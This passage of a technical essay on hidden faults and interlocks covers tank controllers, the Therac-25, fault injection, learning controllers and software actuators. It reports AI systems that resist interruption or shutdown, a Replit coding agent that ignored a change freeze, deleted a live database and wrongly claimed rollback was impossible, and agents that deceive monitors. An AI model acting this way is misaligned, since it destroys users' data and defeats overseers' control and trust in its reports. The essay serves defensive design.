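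The theorem treats the plant as linear. Its guarantee is exact only when measurements have no noise, but its impossibility half holds at any noise level. The theorem also allows for a deliberate attacker who can choose the most misleading values. A random fault in a large system would seldom imitate a safe state so well, but a simple gauge can mislead without an attacker, because a stuck float gives the same reading at 650 and 850 L.

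If a monitor for a group of AI agents reads only the agents' messages, the agents can influence every channel it has, and it cannot tolerate even one corrupt channel. A monitor that relied on the reports from Joo and Kim's agents would have recorded setpoint changes that never happened.

### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and government records.

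The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were older machines to which AECL and a French partner had added a computer for convenience. They could work without it and kept their hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer, gave the software more responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of the earlier programs.

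The Therac-20 contained a software fault related to one behind the Therac-25 accidents. According to BTW Media, the fault could blow fuses or trip breakers, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-20 therefore injured nobody, and its safe record looked like evidence of good software. AECL recognised the fault only after the Therac-25 accidents.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 made the problem worse by leaving out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either. These figures covered only computer hardware failures. The software's failure rate, λ, was unknown, and the λT/2 formula doesn't apply to a fault that is present in every copy from the first day.

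Confidence in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, delayed the diagnosis of its software problem. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the manufacturer, AECL, blamed a microswitch, changed it and told users that safety had improved. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. On 21 March, the machine overdosed a patient in Tyler, Texas. The hospital looked for an electrical fault, found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine overdosed another patient, and this time the investigation found a software problem.

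The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after one pulse at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner explain that the circuit protects against many hardware and software faults because it works independently of both. It serves the same purpose as the tank's level trip. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

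The Therac-20's interlocks correctly stopped the beam, but nobody recognized a blown fuse as evidence about the software. If the tank's level trip acts three times in a month, something ahead of it has failed three times, even though the trip itself worked. Engineers should therefore investigate the controller and the gate after each trip. Before removing an old interlock, they should find out how often it has acted and why.

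### Fault injection

Engineers can look for hidden faults by creating them on purpose. They freeze, delay, bias or kill one signal at a time and record whether the actuator stops. The expected result has to be on paper beforehand, because stopping is not always the right response. For the level reading that the controller and gate share, with the outlet shut, the list could be:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
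|---|---|
| Kill: cut the wire | The reading drops below 4 mA and the gate stops the pump |
| Delay: hold readings back for 20 s | The age check rejects them and the gate stops the pump |
| Freeze: hold the reading at 650 L, with new timestamps | The level trip stops the pump at 850 L |
| Small bias: subtract 10 L | The tank settles at 710 L and nothing trips |
| Large bias: subtract 200 L | The level trip stops the pump at 850 L |

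The record should include which part stopped the pump, how long it took and how high the level rose. If the level trip stops the pump in the "delay" test, the tank doesn't overflow, but the age check has failed. A test sheet that records only whether the pump stopped would hide that fault, much as the Therac-20's interlocks hid its software faults.

A frozen trip switch produces no reaction while the controller works properly. It causes an overflow only in combination with another fault, such as a frozen level reading, so engineers need to test pairs of faults as well as single ones. The tank has six main signals: the level reading, speed command, valve position, stirrer torque, flow and trip switch. With four kinds of fault in each, there are 24 single faults to test and 240 pairs of faults in different signals. Engineers can run most of these tests in a simulator and repeat the most dangerous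 ones on the real tank. Unlike changing a number in the software, pulling out a real wire also tests the terminal and the input card.

A chip has far too many possible faults to test them all. *Characterizing and Improving Resilience of Accelerators to Memory Errors in Autonomous Robots*, by Shah, Xue and colleagues, examines chips that check a robot's path for obstacles. One flipped bit can erase part of the space the robot will pass through from the chip's memory, so that a path with an obstacle in it looks clear. Testing every bit can take 24,000 hours of computing. The researchers ranked the bits by how much surface each flip would expose to obstacles, which reduced the number of experiments by a factor of 23,000. Protecting the highest-ranked data left a rate of dangerous failures about 12 times lower, on average, than protecting the same amount of memory without regard to rank.

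Many fault-injection tools flip a single bit, but in Tung and colleagues' simulations, fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip errors changed only one bit. A controller that survives thousands of single-bit flips may still fail when a defect changes several bits or sets a whole block of results to zero.

A run of successful tests puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the coupling misses a share p of the faults, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance is 5 percent when p is 0.00994. So if 300 trials produce no misses, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no misses, the limit is approximately 3/n. A single miss in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and showing a rate below 0.05 percent would take about 6,000 trials without a miss.

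The trials have to be independent and resemble the faults that occur in service. Unchanged software gives the same output for the same inputs, so freezing the reading at 650 L in 300 identical runs amounts to one trial. The level, the flow, and the timing and size of the fault should vary from run to run. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, by which he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if every hour had been free of failures and typical of later treatments, the same calculation would have shown only that failures came less often than about once in 900 hours.

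Estimating how often an old contactor welds or a float sticks requires field data and proof tests on the installed trip after it has spent a year in the same liquid as the tank's other sensors. Fault injection on new equipment doesn't show these rates.

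## Faults that the controller learns

The hidden faults described so far come from wear, defects and human mistakes. A learning controller can also acquire unsafe behaviour while all the hardware works as designed. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring higher rewards.

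### Using the interlock as a brake

Suppose engineers train the tank's controller with the command gate in place and reward it for each litre it adds. At 790 L, the gate lets at most 1 L/s through, so proposals of 1, 3 and 5 L/s all add 1 L in the next second and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour 1 L/s over the higher rates, and the controller can learn to propose 5 L/s at every level, so that only the gate slows the flow.

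*CBF-RL* (2025) shows a controller's dependence on a safety filter (another name for a command gate) in a simulated goal-reaching task. A controller trained with only the filter did well while the filter was active and much worse without it. A second controller, trained with the same kind of filter and a reward term for safety, still did well without the filter in tests across 1,000 random environments.

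When a controller relies on the gate, the trip behind it has to act more often. If the gate fails and passes every command, a controller that slows down by itself still stops in time. One that relies on the gate takes the tank from 800 L to the trip point in 10 seconds, so every gate failure becomes a demand on the trip.

A controller can come to rely on the trip in the same way. If it trains without a gate and is not penalized when the trip acts, it can learn to run at full speed until the trip cuts the power, because that fills the tank fastest.

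### How extra demands raise the rate of harm

The example device from the section on silent faults develops a hidden failure 0.0175 times a year on average. With yearly tests, it fails on 0.88% of demands. If the tank's trip has this failure rate and has to act once in ten years, the expected overflow rate is 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.0009 a year.

Now suppose the controller fills the tank 40 times a day and lets the trip end every fill, which makes 14,600 demands a year. The tank can overflow only after the trip has failed, and that happens 0.0175 times a year. The next demand then causes an overflow, and somebody repairs the trip. Each failure causes at most one overflow, so the rate can't exceed 0.0175 a year, or one overflow in 57 years. Multiplying the demands by 0.0088 again would greatly overestimate the rate, at 128 overflows a year. The ceiling of 0.0175 is still about 20 times the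 original rate.

Between these extremes, the rate depends on whether a demand arrives before the next test finds the failure. If λ is the failure rate, T the time between tests and D the number of demands a year, arriving at random, then approximately

rate of harm = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one demand falls between the failure and the next test. The rate is about 0.006 a year with one demand a year and 0.016 a year with one demand a month. Most of the increase therefore happens well before the controller uses the trip every day.

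The ceiling holds only for failures that persist until someone repairs them. If a float sticks on one demand in 100 and then frees itself, every demand carries a new risk. The earlier estimate of one overflow every two years with weekly demands was based on this assumption. Frequent use can also raise λ, because a contactor wears each time it interrupts a running motor. Tripling λ would triple the ceiling to about 0.05 a year.

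### Learning to avoid interruptions

One remedy is to deduct reward whenever the trip acts, but this gives the controller an incentive to prevent trips by any means. It can avoid the deduction by slowing down in time or, if it can write to the trip's settings, by raising the limit from 850 to 950 L.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody intended the shutdowns to change which job it prefers.

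They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. In each situation, the agent follows

θ · I · (interruption policy) + (1 − θ · I) · (its own policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The probability that the situation calls for an interruption is I, and the probability that the agent then obeys is θ. An agent that obeys follows the interruption policy, which for the tank would be "0 L/s". An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again, while θ rises towards 1.

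### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table Q of estimated long-run rewards, with an entry for each action in each state. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, both methods move the entry for that action towards a fresh estimate:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state.
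- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and is unrelated to the γ in the tank's gate. If a person forces the agent to stop in the new state, Sarsa uses the value of stopping, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action, even though the agent couldn't take it.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step by passing through a state in which an interruption forces it into an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second 2. If interruptions come at least half the time, the second is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still learns to prefer the second option, while Sarsa can learn to prefer the first.

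Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is safely interruptible, and that Q-learning already is. They also construct an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and show that it can be made safely interruptible too, though no real computer could run it. High ability therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

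### Limits of safe interruptibility

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so it has to ignore some interruptions. One schedule in the paper sets θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and one decision a second, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of interruptions after 12 days. A smaller c reduces this share but leaves the agent fewer chances to explore.

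No engineer would accept a level trip that fails to act on 7 percent of demands. A hard-wired trip always acts, so the proof does not cover it. The controller could then never keep pumping at 850 L, and its Q-learning table would keep the engineers' starting values for that action. If those values were high, the controller would steer toward 850 L for a reward it can never get. Low starting values would avoid this.

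The result also depends on which action the training software records. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) discusses a test in which whisky changes an agent's later actions. Q-learning ignores these changes if it learns from the executed actions. If it learns from the actions it proposed, it treats the changes as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

Suppose the controller proposes 5 L/s when the tank holds 790 L, and the gate reduces this to 1 L/s. If the software records "5 L/s", the controller learns that 5 L/s adds only 1 L at this level, so its model of the tank includes the gate's effect. Recording "1 L/s" keeps its model of the pump correct, but the controller then learns nothing about the 5 L/s it proposed and may keep proposing it.

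A controller that ignores interruptions can keep causing them. The warehouse robot that ignores the rain, for example, keeps going outside and needing a person to fetch it. This is acceptable for an operator's occasional stop, which shouldn't influence how the robot works. A trip is different, because the controller would keep triggering it. For the tank, engineers could deduct reward for any level above 800 L, whether or not the trip acts. The controller would then have a reason to stay below the limit but would gain nothing from disabling the trip.

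Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table like Q, could easily be made safely interruptible. PPO, which was used to train several of the robot controllers described below, is one of these methods. Orseau and Armstrong also note that a scheduled interruption may need a different solution, because an agent that knows maintenance starts at 2 a.m. should prepare for it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several learners that people can interrupt separately. This case is harder because stopping one pump changes how fast a shared tank fills, and the other pump's controller may learn from that change.

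Researchers have also seen language models resist shutdown in tests.

### Compensating for wear until no margin is left

Some controllers adapt to a worn actuator so well that nobody notices the wear. Suppose a process needs a steady 3 L/s from a pump like the tank's, and the flow is proportional to the pump's speed. A controller that adapts raises the speed as the pump wears:

| Remaining capacity | Speed command | Flow |
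|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 3 L/s |
| 80% | 75% | 3 L/s |
| 65% | 92% | 3 L/s |
| 60% | 100% | 3 L/s |
| 50% | 100% | 2.5 L/s |

The flow looks normal until the pump has lost 40 percent of its capacity. If the pump supplied cooling water and an emergency then required 5 L/s, the pump could deliver only 3 L/s, and the flow record would not have shown the loss beforehand.

*Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) describes a controller that adapts like this for a simulated fuel system of a C-130 cargo plane. The system has six tanks, and the controller opens and closes their valves to keep the plane balanced. In one trial, the leftmost engine gradually used more fuel, so the tanks on the left drained faster. The controller kept learning as the fault grew. At high levels of wear, it balanced the fuel better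 than leaving all the valves open or all closed.

The design has no step that detects or diagnoses the fault. Ahmed and colleagues present this as an advantage, because engineers don't need to know in advance what might fail, and the plane can keep flying until its next maintenance. But maintenance crews need to know that something is wearing out. If people monitor only the controller's success, the fault can grow until the controller can no longer compensate for it.

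Other designs deliberately hide the fault from the controller, a technique called fault hiding. *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (Mahdian Zadeh and Ghasemi, 2020) describes an adaptive block placed between the controller and the actuator. In the paper's simulation, the actuator's effectiveness dropped to 65 percent after 15 seconds. The block adjusted the commands to compensate, and the output returned to its intended course without any change to the original controller. Fault hiding is useful for keeping a machine running, as long as the block also reports how much it is hiding.

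### Detecting the hidden wear

An alarm on rising control effort would detect the worn pump. The new pump needs 60 percent speed to deliver 3 L/s, so an alarm set a fifth higher, at 72 percent, would sound when the pump had lost about 17 percent of its capacity. Engineers have to compare speeds at the same flow and under similar conditions, because thicker liquid or a dirty pipe also requires a higher speed.

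Some controllers compensate for a fault without increasing the size of their commands. The valves in the C-130 simulation are either open or closed, so the controller sends fuel by a different route, and the only sign is a change in which valves it opens and how often. A pump controller could similarly run the pump for longer at a lower speed. An alarm should therefore cover running time and the number of operations as well as command size.

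A more precise method estimates how the actuator now responds to commands. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (El-Kebir, Berlin and colleagues, 2023) compares the commands with the motion that follows and calculates the difference between the intended and actual effect. For one pump with one kind of wear, the relation could be a straight line, which two suitable readings would determine. If a command for 2 L/s yields 1.3 L/s and a command for 4 L/s yields 2.6 L/s, the pump delivers 65 percent of the commanded flow. Its maximum is then 3.25 L/s, so the controller can still get 3 L/s by commanding 4.6 L/s, but it can't get 4 L/s.

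The method gives maintenance staff a number and lets the controller identify commands that the actuator cannot carry out. It assumes that the system's state is known exactly, that its normal behaviour is known and that nothing else disturbs it. The demonstration used a mathematical model of a moving heat source, with surgery as the intended application. On a real pump with a noisy flow meter, the method would need many more than two readings.

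### Faults in the training data and the simulator

A controller can also learn a fault from its training data. If the tank's operators relied on the level trip to stop each fill, a controller trained to imitate their recorded actions would do the same. If the level sensor read 10 L low during data collection, the controller may learn to correct for the offset, and that correction would become an error once a technician recalibrated the sensor.

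Anomaly detectors can also learn a fault as normal. They learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. A detector trained on three months of data from a plant with a half-blocked valve treats the blockage as normal, and may raise its first alarm when someone clears the valve.

Regular retraining can also hide slow wear. Suppose the tank's pump loses 1 percent of its remaining capacity each month and a detector sounds an alarm at a 5 percent drop. If engineers retrain the detector every month on the latest data, the alarm never sounds, even though the pump has lost 30 percent of its capacity after three years. If the detector used a fixed reference from when the pump was new, the alarm would sound in the sixth month. The controller for the C-130's fuel system is trained on a model that the software relearns at regular intervals. This works for the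 controller, but a detector that used the same model would always compare the system with its recent, already worn state.

As a controller becomes safer, its recent experience contains fewer dangerous moments, and a filter that keeps learning only from that experience may lose its ability to detect them. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training humanoid robots that guards against this by keeping old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations in the training data. The method also sometimes lets a backup policy act, so that the data includes actions the main controller would avoid.

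Controllers learn a simulator's simplifications in the same way. If the simulated pump stops instantly, the controller can learn to run it at 5 L/s until the level is exactly 700 L. The real pump takes 4 seconds to run down and could add another 20 L. Varying the simulator between training runs makes the controller less dependent on any single error. *CBF-RL* reports that performance fell least for the controller trained with both the filter and the safety reward when the researchers disturbed the simulated motion. But variation helps only with things that someone thought to vary. For example, if the trip always works in the simulator, the controller gets no experience of a failed trip.

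Engineers can reduce these problems by using only data from periods between two successful proof tests and by keeping one reference set that never changes. Deleting every run that ended in a trip is riskier. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is also likely to bias what an agent learns, and for the tank it would remove most of the examples near the limit.

### Training and running with the same filter

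If engineers train the controller without a gate and add one afterwards, the controller may keep proposing commands that the gate rejects. Training it behind the same gate that it will have in service lets it learn what the gate will do to its commands. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) examines three ways of doing this, in simulation and on a small real drone, and argues that doing so improves performance, speeds up learning and can prevent crashes during training.

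The 2025 proof by Oh and colleagues, introduced in the section on command checks, shows that a perfect filter need not reduce long-run performance. Because the proof treats the filter as part of the environment, a learning method that converges in ordinary environments still converges with the filter in place, and no policy it tries during training can leave the safe region.

The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the controller runs behind the same filter after training. A worn pump breaks the assumption that the environment's rules don't change. If engineers tighten the tank's gate after training, the proof no longer covers the controller and gate together, so the engineers need to retrain the controller or at least test it again.

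The filter sped up learning in one of the two simulated driving tasks, where the car got more reward by going fast near a wall. The filter prevented many crashes from which the car would have learned little. The gain was smaller when the car could often reach its goal without going near an obstacle.

However, the proof doesn't limit how often the filter has to step in. A controller that proposes 5 L/s at every level and one that slows down by itself are equally good if the gate turns their proposals into the same flows. The theorem covers performance and safety with a working filter, so it still holds when a controller relies on the filter and thereby raises the number of demands on it.

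### Robots that trained with their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, Johns Hopkins and Princeton, September 2026) tested the advice to train and run a controller with the same filter. Two simulated four-legged robots played a game in which each tried to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the player with that filter in place. For comparison, they trained players with four other methods and tested each with and without the same filter. The table gives the results in percent:

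| Training method | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filter added later | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run after a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 | 40.5 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 69.1 | 91.5 |

The player that trained with the filter won 76.5 percent of its games and was safe in 90.0 percent. Adding a filter late therefore gave most of the safety but little of the skill. Wu and colleagues explain that the other players had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so it interrupted them often. They don't report how often it interrupted each player, which would show how much each one relied on it.

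In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training did more harm. The player whose training runs ended after a violation won 68 percent of its games without the filter and 46 percent with it, and the filter made it no safer. The player trained with the filter won 77.5 percent.

The second game was also tested on a real robot against a human opponent. The robot that had trained with the filter reached its goal in seven of ten attacks and was safe in eight. As a defender, it held the human off in seven of ten games and was safe in nine. The controllers it was compared with had no filter in these tests, so the results don't separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training with it. The samples are also so small that, with eight safe games out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

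Even in simulation, one game in ten included a violation, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their October 2026 work on humanoids, applying Oh and colleagues' theorem to a perfect filter and stating that it gives no guarantee for the learned filter they use. In a walking task that required keeping clear of a protected area, their robot had a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of its unfiltered performance.

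### Measuring how much a controller relies on its gate

*CBF-RL* and *FAITH* differ on whether the reward should include safety. *FAITH* leaves it out because safety and the task can conflict. A small penalty may permit violations, while a large one can make the robot too cautious. In *CBF-RL*, however, the controller needed the safety reward to do well without its filter. The reward would need no safety term if the filter could never fail, but real filters do fail, so for the tank a modest penalty for high levels is probably worth some lost speed.

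Engineers can test whether a controller relies on the gate and the trip by switching both off in a simulator and counting how often the tank overflows. If it rarely overflows, the gate and trip are serving as a backup. If it overflows on most runs, the controller is relying on them to stop the filling. Engineers need to repeat the test each time the controller is retrained, because any update can introduce this reliance.

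During operation, the gate should log every proposal it changes, along with the level and the command it sent instead. A cluster of corrections at the end of each fill suggests that the controller has stopped slowing the fill by itself. The log can't reveal a controller that always proposes the exact maximum the gate allows, because the gate never corrects it. Such a controller leaves no margin for error if the level sensor reads low.

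The number of trips is easier to interpret. If the safety calculation assumes one demand in ten years, two or more in one year should happen by chance only about once in 200 years. After a second trip within a year, engineers should treat the assumed demand rate as wrong and take the controller out of service until they know what caused the trip.

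## Software actuators: databases, cloud systems and trading orders

An AI controller can also act through software. A language-model agent might delete rows from a database, change the settings of a cloud system or send orders to a stock exchange. The tank's protections all have counterparts there:

| Function | Tank | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Prove readiness | Valve open, stirrer running, level below 800 L | Right environment, tested backup, lock held |
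| Limit each command | Highest flow for the current level | Highest number of rows |
| Confirm the effect | Flow meter | A query that counts the remaining rows |
| Remove the energy | Open the contactor | Revoke the credentials |
| Trip and latch | Level trip at 850 L | Circuit breaker that blocks further commands until someone resets it |

The tank takes 60 seconds to fill from its working level, but a database can finish a small deletion in milliseconds, long before a person could react. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the action, or from a way to reverse it afterwards. Stopping halfway is safe when filling the tank, but it can do harm in software. For example, a bank transfer that stops partway may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other.

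### Deleting old records step by step

Suppose the tank's plant stores one level reading a second and keeps the readings for two years. That makes 86,400 readings a day and about 63 million in all. Every night, an agent deletes the readings that have just passed the two-year limit, normally one day's worth. If it reverses the date condition, it will delete the 63 million readings that are still within the limit.

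In a careful design, the agent only proposes the condition, and a command gate runs the deletion. The gate first reads an identifier stored in the database itself, because a prompt that calls the database a test copy is not evidence that it is one. It also takes a lock so that no other job can delete or alter readings in the meantime. It then works through seven steps:

1. **Dry run.** The gate uses the agent's condition in a query that changes nothing and returns the number of matching rows and their oldest and newest dates.
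2. **Row-count limit.** The gate rejects anything above 100,000 rows, which stops the reversed condition. A condition that matched yesterday's readings would pass, since it also covers 86,400 rows, so the gate needs a second rule that no matching row may be less than two years old.
3. **Verified backup.** The gate restores the latest backup into a separate database and compares the contents. A message that the backup job has finished is no better than a valve's "open" command.
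4. **Short-lived permission.** A separate service gives the gate a credential that allows deletions from this one table for five minutes. The agent never holds it.
5. **Transaction.** The gate deletes the rows inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. The number of deleted rows must match the dry run.
6. **Read-back.** Still inside the transaction, the gate checks that no expired readings remain and that the number of newer ones has not fallen.
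7. **Commit.** The database makes the deletion permanent.

### When a check does not answer

Any of these steps can time out, and the right response depends on what has already happened to the data:

| Step without an answer | State of the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run or row-count limit | Unchanged | Stop and try again the next night |
| Backup test | Unchanged | Treat the backup as missing and stop |
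| Permission | Unchanged | Stop; a credential that arrives late expires unused |
| Deletion or read-back | Changed only inside the open transaction | Roll the transaction back |
| Commit | Unknown | Find out what happened before doing anything else |

A connection failure during the commit is the difficult case because the database may already have finished the job. The gate can therefore write the job's unique number into a log table as part of the same transaction. Once the old connection has ended, the gate reconnects and looks for the number. If it is there, the deletion went through. Otherwise, the database discarded it.

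The gate may also crash during a transaction and leave its locks in place. A time limit in the database, like the tank's watchdog, can end a transaction whose client has stopped responding.

In all these cases, the gate fails closed, meaning it blocks the action when it cannot complete the check. A gate that fails open lets the action through. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of computers, lets operators choose between the two for when an external checker does not respond.

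The argument for failing open is that a broken checker should not stop all work. If the checker is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time and an agent makes 1,000 changes a day, failing closed delays about one change a day. Failing open lets about one change a day through unchecked, which may sound like an acceptable risk.

But changes that should be rejected are more likely than others to go unchecked. Counting 63 million rows takes much longer than counting 86,400, so the count is more likely to time out for the reversed condition than for the correct one. An agent that keeps retrying a rejected command is also more likely to send it while the checker is down.

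Failing closed is clearly right for the nightly deletion, because the only consequence is that old readings are kept for an extra day. Some actions can't wait, such as cancelling a mistaken order or closing a network port that exposes private data. Engineers can list these in advance and give them a shorter check, for the same reason the tank's gate still accepts a late "stop" command. The agent should not decide which of its own commands are urgent.

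*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an approval system for cloud changes that fails closed. If the system can't assemble suitable reviewers, it rejects the change or passes it to a person. For emergencies, the paper recommends a separate human override with strong authentication, logging, a limit on how often people can use it and a review afterwards.

### Safeguards that existed only as instructions

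In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries returned no data.

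Two readiness conditions were missing, a separate environment and a lock. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, which SaaStr had not realised. The freeze was only text in a conversation and did not change the agent's access to the database. In an enforced freeze, the database or the gate refuses every write. He and Yu's gate, for example, checks for an administrative freeze before it carries out any change.

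The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, rollbacks included database changes. As in Joo and Kim's tests, the agent's report was unreliable, so people should check such reports against the system itself. The same caution applies to the agent's explanation, reported by Fortune (2025), that it had panicked.

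Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr objected that the planning mode would not enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit has since moved its development databases to separate infrastructure from production.

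Rollback can erase valid data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint contains the database as it was when the checkpoint was made. Restoring a three-hour-old checkpoint therefore also removes whatever customers entered during those three hours, unless someone has saved that data elsewhere.

Engineers may also assume, without testing, that a system is isolated from the internet. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the test machines as having no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left them connected. Neither company noticed until a review in July, although the earliest incidents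 dated from April.

According to Anthropic, one measure that could have prevented the incidents was carefully validating all internet paths before the tests. One way is to try every known route from the test machine to an outside address and start the tests only if every attempt fails. The machine should repeat the attempts during the tests in case someone opens a path later.

### Revoking credentials

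Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from acting, just as cutting the power stops a pump, but not always immediately. Some services check credentials with the issuer on every request, so they refuse the agent's next command. Others accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer. An agent with a one-hour token could therefore keep deleting records for up to an hour after someone revoked its access.

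Five-minute tokens reduce that delay to five minutes. Like the tank's contactor, they are also fail-safe, because the agent loses its access if the service that renews the tokens crashes.

Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so the revocation procedure also has to close existing connections. It should then attempt a harmless write with the old credential and confirm that the database refuses it. Without this test, an overlooked connection would go unnoticed, as a welded contactor would.

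Revoking an agent's access may not stop work that another system has already accepted. A cloud service may still carry out a deletion waiting in its queue, and an exchange may still fill orders the agent placed earlier. Someone needs a separate credential to cancel those orders, because nobody could withdraw them if the firm cut off all its own access, although some exchanges cancel orders automatically when a connection drops.

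### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker sits in front of an interface and counts something, such as errors or deleted rows. When the count passes a limit, the breaker opens and rejects further commands. Programmers mostly use breakers to protect overloaded services, and the usual design closes automatically once a few trial requests succeed. This works for an overload, which often clears on its own. A faulty agent's commands may succeed every time and still do harm, so its breaker should stay open until a person resets it.

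The nightly deletion needs a breaker because the limit of 100,000 rows applies to each command separately. If the gate had no rule about dates, an agent with the reversed condition could respond to the rejection by splitting the job into 631 batches, each within the limit, and delete all 63 million readings. A breaker set at 100,000 rows a day would block the second batch.

Commands can also run at the same time. Suppose ten commands would each delete 90,000 rows, and the breaker checks each one while the day's total is still zero. All ten pass, and together they delete 900,000 rows. To prevent this, the breaker has to add a command's rows to the total before it admits the command, in a single step that no other command can interrupt.

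### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. (The SEC is the US securities regulator, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

The software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the program but didn't retest the old function.

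In late July 2012, a technician at Knight installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function. When the market opened, the flag started the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million on them.

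Several protections could have stopped this, but none was connected to the actuator. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customer orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block new orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a breaker set at $2 million would probably have tripped within seconds.

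Knight relied on people to watch the account instead. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind during heavy trading. In about the last hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

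Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the flag then started the old function on those servers too. The previous version of the software was not a safe state, and a rollback should pass the same readiness checks as any other change. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders before anyone had diagnosed the fault, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do so.

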